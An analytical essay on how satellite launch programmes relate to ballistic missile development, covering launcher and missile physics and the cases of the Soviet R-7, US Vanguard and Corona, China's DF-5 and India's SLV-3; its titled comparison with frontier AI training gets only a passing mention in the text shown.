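# Satellite launch programmes as cover for ballistic missile development, and the comparison with frontier AI training

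## How a satellite launcher and a long-range missile are alike and how they differ

A satellite launcher, which official documents call a space launch vehicle (SLV), is a rocket that places a payload in Earth orbit. A ballistic missile is a rocket that sends a warhead to a distant point on the ground. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and the warhead coasts the rest of the way. Missiles that reach more than 5,500 km are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Intermediate-range missiles reach about 3,000 to 5,500 km, and medium-range missiles about 1,000 to 3,000 km.

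Satellite launchers and long-range missiles share most of their technology. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957 on a modified intercontinental ballistic missile, and governments have had to judge ever since whether a rival's declared space programme is also a missile programme. States are often accused of using satellites as cover, that is, of declaring a satellite purpose to hide or excuse missile development. A similar question arises when a state describes frontier AI training (the training of the largest and most capable AI models of the day) as civilian or commercial.

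The accusation that a satellite programme is cover for missile development depends on how much of the engineering for an ICBM a country has done once it can launch a satellite. Specialists disagree widely about this, partly because they have different ideas of what counts as having a missile.

### Stages, burnout and re-entry

A rocket moves by throwing hot gas backwards. It carries both its fuel and the oxidiser that burns it, because the air is too thin to help at the heights where the rocket mostly operates. As the tanks empty they become dead weight, so designers stack two or three rockets, called stages, on top of one another. When a stage runs out of propellant, it drops away and the next one fires. The stages above the first are called upper stages.

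Burnout is the moment when the last engine stops. After that the payload coasts, so the guidance system has to get its speed, direction and height right by then. Gyroscopes sense how the rocket turns, accelerometers sense how its speed changes, and a computer uses both to steer and to shut the engine down on time. Speed, direction and height at burnout determine both where a warhead lands and which orbit a satellite enters. This similarity is the basis for much of the argument in *The Link Between Space Launch and Missile Technology*, a talk by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of missiles.

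After launch, a satellite stays in orbit, while a warhead comes back through the atmosphere at several kilometres per second inside a heat-shielded body called a re-entry vehicle.

### How fast a missile has to go

Between burnout and re-entry, a warhead follows part of an ellipse that meets the ground, as in the textbook treatment in *Free flight trajectory of a ballistic missile* (2016). Engineers at Convair (1958), an American missile maker, pointed out that infinitely many such paths, from shallow to high, join any two points. The path that needs the least speed sets the minimum burnout speed for a missile of that range.

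The calculation is short. Let R be the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and μ the constant that measures the strength of its gravity (398,600 km³/s²). The Earth's centre sits at one of the two foci of the ellipse. The speed v at ground level fixes the ellipse's long axis, 2a, through v² = μ(2/R − 1/a), so the slowest shot has the shortest long axis. At any point on an ellipse, the distances to the two foci add up to 2a. The launch point lies R from the Earth's centre, and it lies closest to the other focus when that focus sits halfway along the straight line through the Earth to the target. This makes the second distance R·sin(ψ/2), where ψ = range/R is the angle between launch point and target as seen from the Earth's centre. So 2a = R(1 + sin(ψ/2)), and

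v² = (2μ/R) · sin(ψ/2) / (1 + sin(ψ/2))

| Target | Minimum burnout speed (km/s) | Angle above the horizon at burnout | Greatest height (km) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 km away | 3.0 | 43° | 240 |
| 2,000 km away | 4.1 | 41° | 460 |
| 3,000 km away | 4.9 | 38° | 660 |
| 5,500 km away | 6.1 | 33° | 1,040 |
| 8,000 km away | 6.8 | 27° | 1,260 |
| 10,000 km away | 7.2 | 22° | 1,320 |
| Circular orbit at 200 km | 7.8 | 0° | 200 |

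The formula assumes a round Earth that does not turn, no air, and burnout at ground level, but it still agrees with fuller orbit calculations. Fisher (2019), in *Orbit calculations between two points on Earth*, calculated the speeds a missile from Pyongyang would need to reach ten cities. The formula gives the same figures for San Francisco (7.02 km/s to travel 9,027 km) and Washington (7.36 km/s to travel 11,082 km). Fisher also applied the orbit equations to North Korea's November 2017 test of the Hwasong-15 missile, which was fired almost straight up, climbed to 4,475 km and came down 950 km away. The calculated burnout speed is 7.2 km/s, which on a flatter path would carry the same payload about 10,000 km.

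Each additional kilometre of range requires less extra speed than the one before. Increasing a missile's range from 1,000 km to 5,500 km takes another 3.1 km/s, but increasing it from 5,500 km to 10,000 km takes only another 1.1 km/s. At a range of half the Earth's circumference, the formula gives 7.9 km/s, the speed of a circular orbit at ground level. A low satellite needs only 0.6 km/s more than a 10,000 km missile, and a rocket that can put a given mass into orbit has enough speed to send the same mass to almost any target on Earth.

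The two rockets follow different paths. At burnout, the satellite must be flying level, while the long-range warhead must be climbing at 20 degrees or more toward a peak several times higher than a low orbit.

### What one upper stage can carry

The rocket equation links speed to mass. If a stage throws out its exhaust at speed vₑ, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as the propellant burns, it gains

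Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀/m₁)

An upper stage with 10 t of propellant, 1 t of tanks and engine (its dry mass) and an exhaust speed of 2.8 km/s could gain 2.8 × ln(11/1), or 6.7 km/s, with no payload. That is too little to reach orbit, so it needs another stage beneath it. In this example, the lower stage brings it to 3.3 km/s.

To put a satellite in orbit at 7.8 km/s, the upper stage must add 4.5 km/s. With an exhaust velocity of 2.8 km/s, this requires a mass ratio of e^(4.5/2.8), or 4.99. The stage weighs 11 t fuelled and 1 t empty, so with a payload of P tonnes the ratio is (11 + P)/(1 + P), which gives a payload of about 1.5 t. To send a warhead 10,000 km, the stage must add only 3.9 km/s. The required ratio falls to 4.03, and the same hardware can carry about 2.3 t, roughly 50% more.

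The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a 1987 arrangement among supplier states to restrict exports of rockets and drones, places its tightest limits on rockets that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The MTCR annex handbook (2017), written by the US government, warns that a launcher for satellites under 500 kg might be able to send more than 500 kg farther than 300 km, so officials who license rocket exports have to allow for this.

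The example overstates what the missile can carry, though. It leaves out the lower stage, which has to lift the extra load. If that stage has 60 t of propellant, 6 t of dry mass and an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s, it ends up about 0.07 km/s slower, and the 2.3 t falls to about 2.2 t. The example also counts the re-entry vehicle's heat shield as payload, although the shield is not useful payload for someone who wants to deliver a bomb. It also ignores air drag, the Earth's rotation and whether the rocket's frame can bear a heavier nose.

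Gravity is the largest omission. An upper stage that climbs at 20 degrees loses about 3 metres per second of speed for every second it burns. A stage with a weak engine that takes 200 seconds longer than a strong one to empty the same tanks therefore loses roughly 0.6 km/s more, as much as the missile saved by not going into orbit. The stage gains extra height in exchange for some of that speed, so the real penalty is smaller, but how much of the 2.3 t remains still depends on the engine. A launcher's upper stage loses much less speed to gravity because it flies nearly level for most of its burn.

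### What the two rockets share

Elleman, in *Prelude to an ICBM*, judged in 2013 that the technologies and components of launchers and long-range missiles were very similar, if not the same. He had spent 20 years developing ballistic missiles at Lockheed Martin before he became an analyst. His list, which he repeated with small additions in 2019, runs as follows:

- Powerful engines. Both rockets have to lift tens of tonnes off the ground, and an engine that does it for one will do it for the other.
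- Light, strong tanks and frames. By the rocket equation, every kilogram that a designer takes off an upper stage's dry mass becomes a kilogram of payload.
- Staging, meaning the clean separation of a spent stage and the firing of the next one in near-vacuum.
- Inertial guidance, the gyroscopes and accelerometers that work without any signal from outside.
- Separation of the payload from the last stage.
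- Tracking and telemetry, the radio equipment through which engineers follow a flight and find out what went wrong.

The Wisconsin Project's staff drew up a longer list of what India learned through foreign help with its space programme, all of which they consider identical to what a missile builder needs to know. The list covers ground equipment and how to make propellant, nozzles, motor cases and insulation, steer a rocket by turning its thrust, assemble a whole vehicle, and analyse failures.

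The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) took nearly as strong a position in public. According to the Associated Press (AP) report *Launch Technology Could Be Nuclear* (1998), it told a Senate subcommittee that launchers and missiles use identical or similar technology for staging, guidance, rocket motors and even re-entry vehicles. A CIA chart listed only the payload as substantially different. Re-entry vehicles are an odd inclusion, since most satellites never come back. In unpublished briefing papers, which AP also obtained, the CIA was more cautious, warning that gyroscopes and accelerometers adequate for a launcher might not be good enough for a missile.

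### Where they part

The upper-stage engines are the first thing to compare, because they are visible in the design before anything flies. A satellite launcher works well with weak engines that burn for a long time, while a long-range missile needs strong ones that finish quickly, for the reason given with the gravity figures above. Elleman's *Iran's Satellite Launch* (2019) used this difference to argue that Iran's Simorgh, which has low-thrust engines in its second and third stages, was designed as a satellite launcher. A missile with weak upper stages would perform poorly but could still reach its target. *Satellites, Warheads and Rockets* (2015), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, estimated that a militarised version of the Unha-3, a North Korean launcher, might carry 800 kg to Washington, and judged that North Korea could probably just manage to build a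 warhead that light.

Nearly everyone accepts that re-entry is a difference between a long-range missile and a satellite launcher. A warhead that arrives from 1,000 km away meets the atmosphere at about 3 km/s, and one from 10,000 km away at about 7.2 km/s. Heating depends on kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the faster warhead has to shed nearly six times as much energy, which is also about six times what a kilogram of TNT releases. Elleman argues that the shield needs special materials and that engineers have to prove them in flight. *Space Power Interests* (Hayes, 1997) lists re-entry vehicles and heat shields, along with tracking and control, as what a state still has to master if it starts from a launcher to acquire long-range missiles. An ordinary satellite launch gives no practice in any of this, though a space programme that brings capsules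 back to Earth does.

Accuracy matters far more for a missile than for a satellite launcher. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, gave an example in *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems* (1993). If a valve closes a quarter of a second late on a 1,000 km missile that is gaining 100 m/s every second, the warhead flies 25 m/s too fast and lands about 17 km beyond its target. At a range of 10,000 km, each extra metre per second moves the impact point about 6 km by the minimum-speed formula, so the same error causes a miss of about 150 km. A satellite released into a 200 km orbit 25 m/s too fast would rise about 85 km too high on the far side of the Earth, which might be acceptable to its owners.

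How much poor guidance limits a launcher's use as a missile depends on the warhead. The Wisconsin Project cites the Cox Committee, a US House committee that investigated technology transfers to China, for the view that most launcher guidance is accurate enough to hit a large city with a nuclear weapon. OTA's analysts likewise considered accuracy less important than the chance of a nuclear weapon getting near its target at all. Poor guidance would rule out attacks on missile silos or airfields, and it would make a conventional warhead nearly useless.

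Propellant distinguishes launchers from missiles less clearly. The engines with the fastest exhaust burn fuels and oxidisers that need deep cooling, which suits a launch scheduled in advance but suits a weapon badly. Missile builders prefer solid fuel, which can stay in the motor for years, or storable propellant, a liquid fuel and oxidiser that keep without deep cooling. Even storable propellant can delay a launch, as Unha-3's corrosive liquids need hours of work at the pad. Solid fuel is hard to make. OTA compared mixing it to stirring sand evenly into honey, and a crack or void in the hardened charge can burst the motor. Engineers also can't stop the burn by closing a valve, so they have to vent the motor or steer in a way that wastes the surplus energy. Launcher builders who take on these problems are learning the hardest part of building a modern missile. Elleman thought protests against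 Simorgh were a waste of diplomatic capital, but said that Iran's rivals would be right to protest if Iran began to use large solid-fuel boosters on its launchers.

Size hardly matters for a satellite launcher, which stands on a known pad in peacetime. An enemy will try to destroy a missile before it flies, so its owners hide it, move it or bury it. Simorgh's first stage is more than 17 m long and 2.4 m wide and weighs over 75 tonnes, so Elleman judges the rocket poorly suited to a mobile launcher. A silo could hold a rocket that big, but a small country would find its silos hard to conceal, and an opponent with good satellites could watch them.

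Readiness may be the least obvious difference, as Elleman put it in 2019. A satellite launch crew checks its rocket for days or weeks, waits for good weather, and stops the countdown if anything looks wrong. The North Korean crew took about two weeks to assemble, check and fuel the Unha-3 that reached orbit in December 2012. On the American Minuteman I, a solid-fuel ICBM, the last steps are closing a safety switch about 20 seconds before lift-off and starting the batteries at 14 seconds (Baylor 2016, *Minuteman Trajectory Simulation*). An army that expects to come under attack first needs readiness close to the Minuteman's, and a satellite launch programme gives its crews no practice at that.

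Elleman wrote in 2013 that a proven satellite launcher would still need a half-dozen or more flight tests as a missile before anyone could call it combat ready. By 2019 he was saying a dozen or more. He derived neither number; both seem to rest on what other states had done, and the Soviet Union flew about two dozen of its first ICBM before fielding it. No single number is right, because how many tests are enough depends on how much doubt the owner and the enemy will accept. A missile that works only 68% of the time has about a one-in-ten chance of passing six tests in a row, and one that works 83% of the time has about the same chance of passing twelve. Satellite launches count toward the total if the missile is the same rocket with a different nose. They count for little if, as 38 North expected of North Korea, the eventual missile is a new design that reuses an engine and perhaps some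 guidance hardware from the launcher.

The US-written MTCR handbook names payload and intended use as the critical differences between launchers and missiles, and says that a weapon payload and different guidance software would turn a launcher into a missile. Elleman says that satellite launches deal with only a fraction of a missile's problems. I think these statements contradict each other less than they seem to.

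The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The handbook covers whether a rocket could carry a weapon at all, which is the right question for an export licence, while Elleman considers whether a military could rely on it in a war. A state that hopes to deter a much stronger enemy with one or two nuclear warheads might settle for a missile that falls between these two standards. For such a state, the differences in accuracy and test numbers matter less, but re-entry and survival before launch remain serious obstacles.

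### What people mean by cover

Accusations of cover run together three claims that need different evidence.

One kind of cover is disguise, where the satellite purpose is false or a pretext and the real work is on a missile. The states that joined the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles, agreed that launcher programmes "should not be used to conceal" missile programmes, in the text reprinted by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They also agreed to notify one another of launches in advance. The Arms Control Association reported that, under the code, such openness does not justify the programmes themselves. A state can use disguise to hide its aim or a particular test, but not the rocket. OTA's analysts observed that states advertise their space programmes with pride, and that outsiders who watch the launches can usually work out range and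 payload, though guidance is harder to judge.

Evidence of disguise therefore comes from features that a satellite launch does not need, such as a flight path that climbs steeply at burnout or strong upper stages on a rocket that carries only light satellites. The 38 North analysis describes a subtler method, in which engineers put a re-entry vehicle under the nose cone, cut the last stage's burn short, pass this off as an accident, and let the vehicle fall into the ocean at ICBM speed. A ship waiting near the impact point to collect data and wreckage would reveal the test. The analysis also lists missiles of the launcher's type in hardened silos as a warning sign if satellite launches are continuing. A working satellite in orbit is evidence against disguise, but a failed launch is weak evidence either way because honest programmes also fail often.

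Another claim, which does not require anyone to be lying, is that the satellite programme is real but also teaches missile makers. Under a separate clause of the Hague Code, states pursuing the benefits of space must not contribute to the spread of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The HCoC and Space* treats that clause as an acknowledgement of the link between launchers and missiles. To support the claim, an analyst has to identify something the two programmes share, such as an engine, a factory, a test stand or a team of engineers. The Wisconsin Project's staff do this for China when they point out that the same people design the guidance of its launchers and its missiles. The analyst must also show that engineers learned the lesson on the launcher before they needed it for the missile. Even then, the size of the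 effect remains uncertain. According to 38 North, Unha gave North Korea its first clean stage separation and its first clusters of engines, but a missile team might have learned both from missile tests a few years later. Although it is easy to prove that some knowledge passed from a launcher to a missile, it is hard to prove that the missile would not exist otherwise.

The remaining claim is that the programme is a hedge, a real civilian effort that a government also keeps as an option for a later weapon. Hayes's table has a separate line for "overlapping, opaque" launcher and missile programmes, which is roughly how a hedge looks from outside. This claim is the hardest of the three to establish, because the government may not have decided anything yet, and flights cannot provide evidence of a decision that nobody has made. Records of what leaders said to one another would be the best evidence,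 but outsiders seldom see them while the matter is still urgent. Without those records, an analyst can look for choices that make the space programme worse and make sense only if a weapon might follow. If there are no such choices, the same charge could be made against every country that has built a launcher. Examples would be solid fuel where liquid would lift more, a mobile launcher for a rocket that could use a fixed pad, military control over satellites with civilian users, or heat-shield research in a programme with no plans to bring anything back.

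## 1957 to 1981: missiles that became satellite launchers

When the Soviet Union, the United States and China launched their first satellites, each was already flight-testing long-range missiles. None of them needed a space programme as cover, because their rivals knew they were building missiles.

Missiles came first largely because of cost. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) describes how a group of civilian scientists reviewed satellite studies for the American defence department in March 1948. They judged a satellite technically feasible, but thought neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use that would justify the expense. Governments did think nuclear-armed missiles were worth the expense, and a rocket built for a warhead needed only modest changes to carry a satellite.

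### The R-7 and Sputnik

Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev started work on the R-7 missile in 1954 and first flew it in May 1957. They had planned a satellite for it well before that flight. The government approved a heavy scientific satellite by decree on 30 January 1956, according to a Soviet planning document reproduced by the history site Nebraska Studies. The launch was due in 1957, at the start of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran until the end of 1958. The satellite launched on 4 October 1957 was far simpler, an aluminium sphere that weighed 83.6 kg according to NASA. Elleman reports that Korolev's team took a handful of prototypes out of the missile trials to launch satellites and lunar probes.

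The Soviet Union deployed no more than six R-7s as weapons and soon replaced them with missiles that were easier to base. The R-7 lasted much longer as a launcher, and by 2013 its descendants had flown more than 1,800 space missions. Its great size and deep-cooled liquid oxygen were handicaps in a weapon but mattered little in a launcher.

### Redstone, Thor, Atlas, Titan and the Vanguard exception

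The United States also turned missiles into satellite launchers. The Army developed its short-range Redstone from the wartime German V-2. A Redstone derivative with extra stages launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958, and Redstones later carried the first American astronauts. The Thor intermediate-range missile was developed into the Delta launchers, and the Atlas and Titan ICBMs into launchers of the same names.

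Vanguard was the exception, a rocket designed only to launch satellites and never used as a missile. It put a satellite into orbit in March 1958. The government had preferred it for launching the country's first satellite, although the Redstone was further along. NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*, a chapter of the agency's official Vanguard history, describes how a committee under the engineer Homer Stewart compared three proposals in the summer of 1955.

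| Proposal | Rocket | Planned satellite | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army, "Orbiter" | Redstone missile with clusters of small solid-fuel rockets | 2.3 kg | Little scientific value and little room for growth |
| Naval Research Laboratory | Viking research rocket with new upper stages | 18 kg | Narrow margins, and upper stages still largely untested |
| Air Force | Atlas ICBM | 68 kg | Would delay the ICBM |

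The committee set the Atlas aside. On 3 August three members voted for the Navy plan and two for the Army's. The remaining two, who said they were not missile experts, also backed the Navy plan. An eighth member was ill and, according to later rumour, would have backed the Army.

The whole committee thought the Navy's tracking system and instruments were better. The majority also expected its rocket to develop into something more useful and not to interfere with weapons programmes. Appearances also mattered to supporters of the Navy plan, who argued that the military and scientific projects should stay as separate as possible, and that the Viking was "a research rocket, not a weapon". NASA's historians infer that these members also wanted a civilian laboratory in charge so that the project would seem less military, though nobody said so explicitly. Some members disliked using a descendant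 of the V-2, but Stewart said later that this had little effect on the decision.

Many scientists outside the Pentagon assumed that secrecy had decided the committee's choice, since a classified missile seemed unsuitable for an international research year. But the committee knew from the start that any launcher's guidance system would be secret, so this argument carried little weight. Clifford Furnas, who voted with the minority, said the committee would have liked to combine the Army's rocket with the Navy's instruments. Rivalry between the services ruled that out, and he called the choice between the two plans a toss-up.

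The government did have another purpose, which it kept from the public. According to Hall, a panel on surprise attack led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported to Eisenhower early in 1955 and recommended a small scientific satellite. The satellite would establish "freedom of space", a legal right for any country's satellites to pass over any other country, so that military satellites could follow. The National Security Council's paper NSC 5520 recommended both a scientific satellite and work on reconnaissance satellites. In public, the White House presented the satellite as the American contribution to the IGY (*Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955*).

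Evidence from inside the Pentagon counts against some historians' conclusion that officials chose Vanguard because it looked civilian and so suited the plan for overflight. On 16 August 1955 Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defence and a main advocate of that plan, nearly overturned the committee's decision by arguing for an Army rocket with the Navy's satellite on top. He would hardly have done so if the plan had required a civilian-looking rocket.

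The decision probably cost the United States time. Major General Leslie Simon of the Army promised that, if approval came at once, a first orbital flight would take place in January 1957, nine months before Sputnik. Milton Rosen of the Naval Research Laboratory first estimated that Vanguard would need 30 months, then accepted 18 under pressure from the competition. It took exactly 30.

### What Washington concluded from Sputnik

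Sputnik had passed over the United States twice before Radio Moscow announced it. Eisenhower had expected a Soviet satellite and welcomed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, which drew on declassified archives. The Soviet Union had sent a satellite over other countries without asking them, which helped set the precedent he wanted. *How Our Space Policy Evolved* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) reported that one senior official had predicted the public would forget the event within six months.

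The public concluded instead that the United States had fallen behind in rocketry. Prestige became a reason in itself to launch satellites, and in January 1958 the National Security Council included them in its list of top-priority programmes. Gleason recorded in *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* that the list covered the IGY satellites and any others with "key political, scientific, psychological or military import".

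The R-7 rocket that launched Sputnik was an ICBM still being tested, so Americans who saw a missile behind the satellite were right. They were wrong to infer a large missile force from the launch, which showed that the rocket could work but not how many the Soviet Union was building. American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force were far too high until 1961, when analysts used photographs from American satellites to correct them.

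### Corona under the name Discoverer

Those photographs came from Corona, a spy satellite programme that Eisenhower approved on 7 February 1958. *CORONA*, a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, explains how the government hid the programme. The press had linked an Air Force satellite project to reconnaissance soon after Sputnik. Eisenhower therefore had the Air Force pretend to cancel the part that would return film to Earth, and secretly moved that part to the CIA. Richard Bissell, who already ran the U-2 spy plane programme, took charge. The Space Review credits him with the idea of freedom of space.

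The government could hide the cameras on the satellites but not the launches. From 1959 it launched the satellites on Thor rockets under the name Discoverer, and officials described the flights as scientific and engineering missions. The first film came back in August 1960 in a heat-shielded capsule.

Discoverer was a disguise in the strict sense, a series of real satellites with a false announced purpose, but it hid espionage, not missile development. The Thor rocket was already a known missile, and the deception did nothing to advance it. A Soviet analyst who studied only the rocket would have missed the secret. The useful clues were the satellites' near-polar orbits, which passed over all of the Soviet Union, and the capsules they dropped for recovery.

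### China's paired missiles and launchers

China developed its missiles and launchers in pairs. In March 1965 its rocket academy proposed developing four types of missile in eight years, including the DF-3 and DF-4. The DF-3 was a single-stage intermediate-range missile that first flew in December 1966 and entered service in 1971. The DF-4 added a second stage. The Long March 1 (CZ-1) satellite launcher added a small solid-fuel third stage to the DF-4 design. All three rockets used the same first stage.

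The Long March 1 launched China's first satellite on 24 April 1970, between the DF-4's first test flight in December 1969 and its third in November 1970. Elleman records further DF-4 trials from May 1976 to November 1977 and again in 1980. The missile became ready for combat only in late 1980, a decade after the satellite launch.

The DF-5 was China's first ICBM, and the Long March 2 (CZ-2) launcher was built from it. China also planned an orbital weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' page *DF-6* describes a DF-5 with a third stage that would put a warhead into a very low orbit, then brake it onto its target before it completed one circuit. In 1970 China planned to have this weapon ready by 1974, but later cancelled it. The Soviet Union tested such a weapon in the late 1960s and gave most of the test flights numbers in its Kosmos satellite series. A rocket that reaches orbit is therefore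 usually, but not always, a satellite launcher.

### Did satellite launches rescue the DF-5?

The DF-5 offers the strongest case for a satellite programme helping an ICBM. Elleman noted that the missile did not fly between 1973 and 1979, while the Long March 2 flew four times on boosters left over from the missile programme. He thought it reasonable to conclude that these launches solved at least some of the problems that had stalled the DF-5. The technical history *The Chinese DF-5 missile* and FAS give enough dates to test his conclusion.

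| Date | DF-5 missile | Long March 2 launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1971 | First flight | |
| April 1973 | Explodes in flight | |
| October 1973 | Programme stops | Receives the four remaining missiles |
| November 1974 | | First launch fails |
| May 1975 | Work resumes on a redesigned first stage | |
| November 1975 to January 1978 | | Three launches succeed |
| 1979 | At least four flights at partial range | |
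| February 1980 | Last partial-range flight | |
| May 1980 | Two long-range flights into the Pacific | |
| August 1981 | Enters service | |

The sequence fits Elleman's inference well. A failed missile became a launcher, which failed once and then succeeded three times before missile flights resumed. FAS dates the resumption to January 1979 and Elleman dates it to June, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

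China converted four missiles of the old design, and the Long March 2 flew four times in this period. If those were the same four rockets, the launches did not test the redesigned first stage unless engineers had fitted new parts to old boosters. The launches could still have shown that the rest of the vehicle worked, including the second stage, stage separation and guidance, and they gave crews practice in preparing and tracking it. This would have helped the missile programme less than proving the fix for the missile's main fault.

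Our China Story's *China successfully test launched full-range ICBM, the "Dongfeng-5"* instead attributes the DF-5's early failures to haste and to the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's political campaign of 1966 to 1976. The end of that campaign would have helped both missiles and launchers, which makes it harder to credit the satellite launches with all the later improvement. But it cannot explain the whole recovery, because the Long March 2 first succeeded in November 1975, while the campaign was still under way.

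The satellite and missile programmes also competed for rockets. Four rockets carried satellites and so could not fly as missiles. A missile flight would have tested the same stages and also a warhead's re-entry. FAS reports that China launched no satellites between January 1978 and September 1981, and suggests that DF-5 testing may have been the reason. The satellite flights clearly helped the missile's engineers if China would otherwise have left the four old missiles in storage, but they may have slowed the DF-5 if China would soon have fired them as missiles.

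The Long March 2's payloads make the case a little stronger than ordinary satellites would, because they carried capsules that returned to Earth, which required China's engineers to build heat shields. A capsule from low orbit enters the atmosphere at about 7.8 km/s, faster than the roughly 7.0 km/s of a warhead fired over the 9,070 km that the DF-5 covered on 18 May 1980. But a capsule can enter at a shallow angle and slow down gradually, while an accurate warhead has to descend much more steeply.

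Even with this help, the DF-5 needed at least seven more flights as a missile before it entered service. The satellite launches probably shortened its recovery, but the dates alone are not enough to tell by how much. China had designed the missile before the launcher and already had its engines and boosters. India later did the reverse and built a missile from a satellite launcher.

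## 1963 to 1995: India's satellite launcher becomes a missile, and export rules cover both

India put a satellite into orbit before it had a long-range missile, then built a missile around the launcher's largest stage. No other country has so clearly moved hardware from a satellite launcher to a missile. India's rocket programme began as scientific research, with American help.

### Wallops Island and the request for Scout

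In 1963 NASA trained a small group of Indian engineers to fly sounding rockets, which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere and fall back without reaching orbit. That November the group launched an American sounding rocket from Thumba, near India's southern tip. One of the trainees was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who later ran India's first launcher project and then its missile programme. He spent about four months at NASA centres, including Wallops Island in Virginia, where NASA was flying its Scout rocket. Scout was a four-stage, solid-fuel launcher for small satellites, assembled largely from military rocket motors.

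China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Maharaj (2011) describes India's response in *Space for Development*, drawing on American archives and interviews with Indian engineers. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and Vikram Sarabhai, the physicist who founded the space programme, wanted a technical feat that would restore India's prestige, and asked NASA about a small launcher. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international affairs, estimated in February 1965 that India would need seven to ten years and $55–65 million. Sarabhai had a $25 million plan that relied on French and Japanese technology.

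Bhabha raised the question with Frutkin in person later that month. Frutkin replied on 10 March that India could in principle buy Scout rockets for research, but that the technology for making them was a separate matter for the State Department's arms export officials. NASA did send some unclassified technical reports on Scout.

Sarabhai asked for American help again after China launched a satellite in April 1970, and American officials argued about the request for three years. The embassy in New Delhi thought cooperation would let Americans see what the Indians were doing, and noted that India could get help from other countries. But it worried more that American help might speed up an Indian nuclear delivery system. NASA officials considered launching a Scout rocket from Indian soil, partly in the hope that India would then drop its own launcher.

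In April 1973 David Schneider of the State Department wrote that the programme looked peaceful so far, but was "developing the technological capability for a missile system" if the Indian government ever wanted one. This was a good judgement because it separated what India could do from what it had decided to do, and nine years later the government decided to develop one. In June 1973 another official advised against selling India gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the United States never transferred the launcher technology.

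Frutkin later said he had favoured helping. He expected India to get its launcher eventually, with or without American goodwill. India reached orbit in 1980, fifteen years after Bhabha's enquiry, so refusal may have delayed the project by some years but did not stop it.

### Was the SLV-3 a copy of Scout?

India's launcher was the SLV-3, a four-stage solid-fuel rocket that weighed 17 tonnes. Its first flight failed in August 1979. On 18 July 1980 an SLV-3 put the 35 kg satellite Rohini into orbit.

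In *India's Missiles* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1989), Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, made the best-known charge about the SLV-3's origins, that its design was virtually identical to Scout's. In a later talk for the Wisconsin Project, he called the SLV-3 "an exact copy" and said that Indian engineers had seen Scout's blueprints at Wallops Island. Kalam disagreed, telling Maharaj in 2009 that the rocket was "100 percent indigenous".

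| | Scout | SLV-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages | Four, all solid fuel | Four, all solid fuel |
| Length | About 23 m | About 23 m |
| Guidance | Open loop: follows a preset path and corrects only the rocket's attitude | Open loop |
| First-stage motor | Cast in one piece | Made in segments, in a steel of French specification |
| First-stage steering | Vanes in the exhaust | Movable fin tips, and fluid injected into the exhaust |
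| Satellite | About 45 kg at first, 175 kg in later versions | About 40 kg |

The two rockets share a layout that any engineer could have taken from published reports. If India had worked from blueprints, the rockets would also have had similar parts and manufacturing methods, but these differ. Milhollin's evidence in 1989 was Kalam's training, the unclassified reports and Bhabha's enquiry. The letter he cites as NASA's reply promised India no technology. Maharaj found no sign in the archives that NASA had handed over blueprints. He agrees with the Indian writer Gopal Raj that India's engineers worked from open reports and scaled up their own sounding rockets.

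But Kalam's account is no more accurate. The steel came to India through Centaure, a French sounding rocket that Indian engineers made under licence. A French company supplied the inertial guidance unit for the first flights, and German engineers tested a model of the first stage in a wind tunnel in Cologne. When the American government blocked the sale of a table for vibration tests, a British company sold India one. C. R. Sathya, who was working on glass-fibre casings, visited Wallops Island in 1971 to study Scout's upper stages. His team also obtained a cut piece of an American casing, from which he learned how to approach the joints, the most difficult part of the design.

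The SLV-3 was therefore an Indian rocket that followed an American design, and many of its difficult parts drew partly on European technology. These origins matter little to whether a launch programme can serve as cover, since a missile maker can use a motor whoever designed it. They matter more for export policy. If NASA had given India blueprints, it could have prevented the SLV-3 by refusing them. If the engineers needed only open reports, suppliers could only have slowed them by withholding materials, instruments and test equipment.

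### Did India plan a missile from the start?

A few internal records that could show whether India's launcher was a hedge have become public. In July 1972 Y. J. Rao, who had led the design of the SLV-3, wrote a feasibility study of ballistic missiles that would use the launcher's booster and the Rohini sounding rockets. India had fought a war with Pakistan seven months earlier, and the SLV-3 would not reach orbit for another eight years. The study shows that people inside the space organisation were thinking about a missile while they were designing the launcher. Maharaj treats it as documentary proof that the launcher had a dual purpose, which goes a little too far, because engineers often study things their governments never build.

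In July 1974, two months after India's first nuclear test, Satish Dhawan, the head of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), publicly discussed whether India could build a missile. Subramanian Swamy, a member of parliament, asked him whether India's solid propellant and guidance system were good enough for an intermediate-range missile. Dhawan said they were, and that ISRO could produce one if the government wished. He gave the propellant's specific impulse, a measure of how much push each kilogram delivers, as 240 seconds. American diplomats reported to Washington that anything above 230 seconds gave India the capability.

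No such threshold exists, since range also depends on how many stages the rocket has and how light they are when empty. But Dhawan's number was sound. The SLV-3's first stage burned 8,951 kg of propellant in 50 seconds at an average thrust of 43,021 kg, which gives a specific impulse of about 240 seconds. His claim about a missile was premature, because ISRO had not yet flown the launcher.

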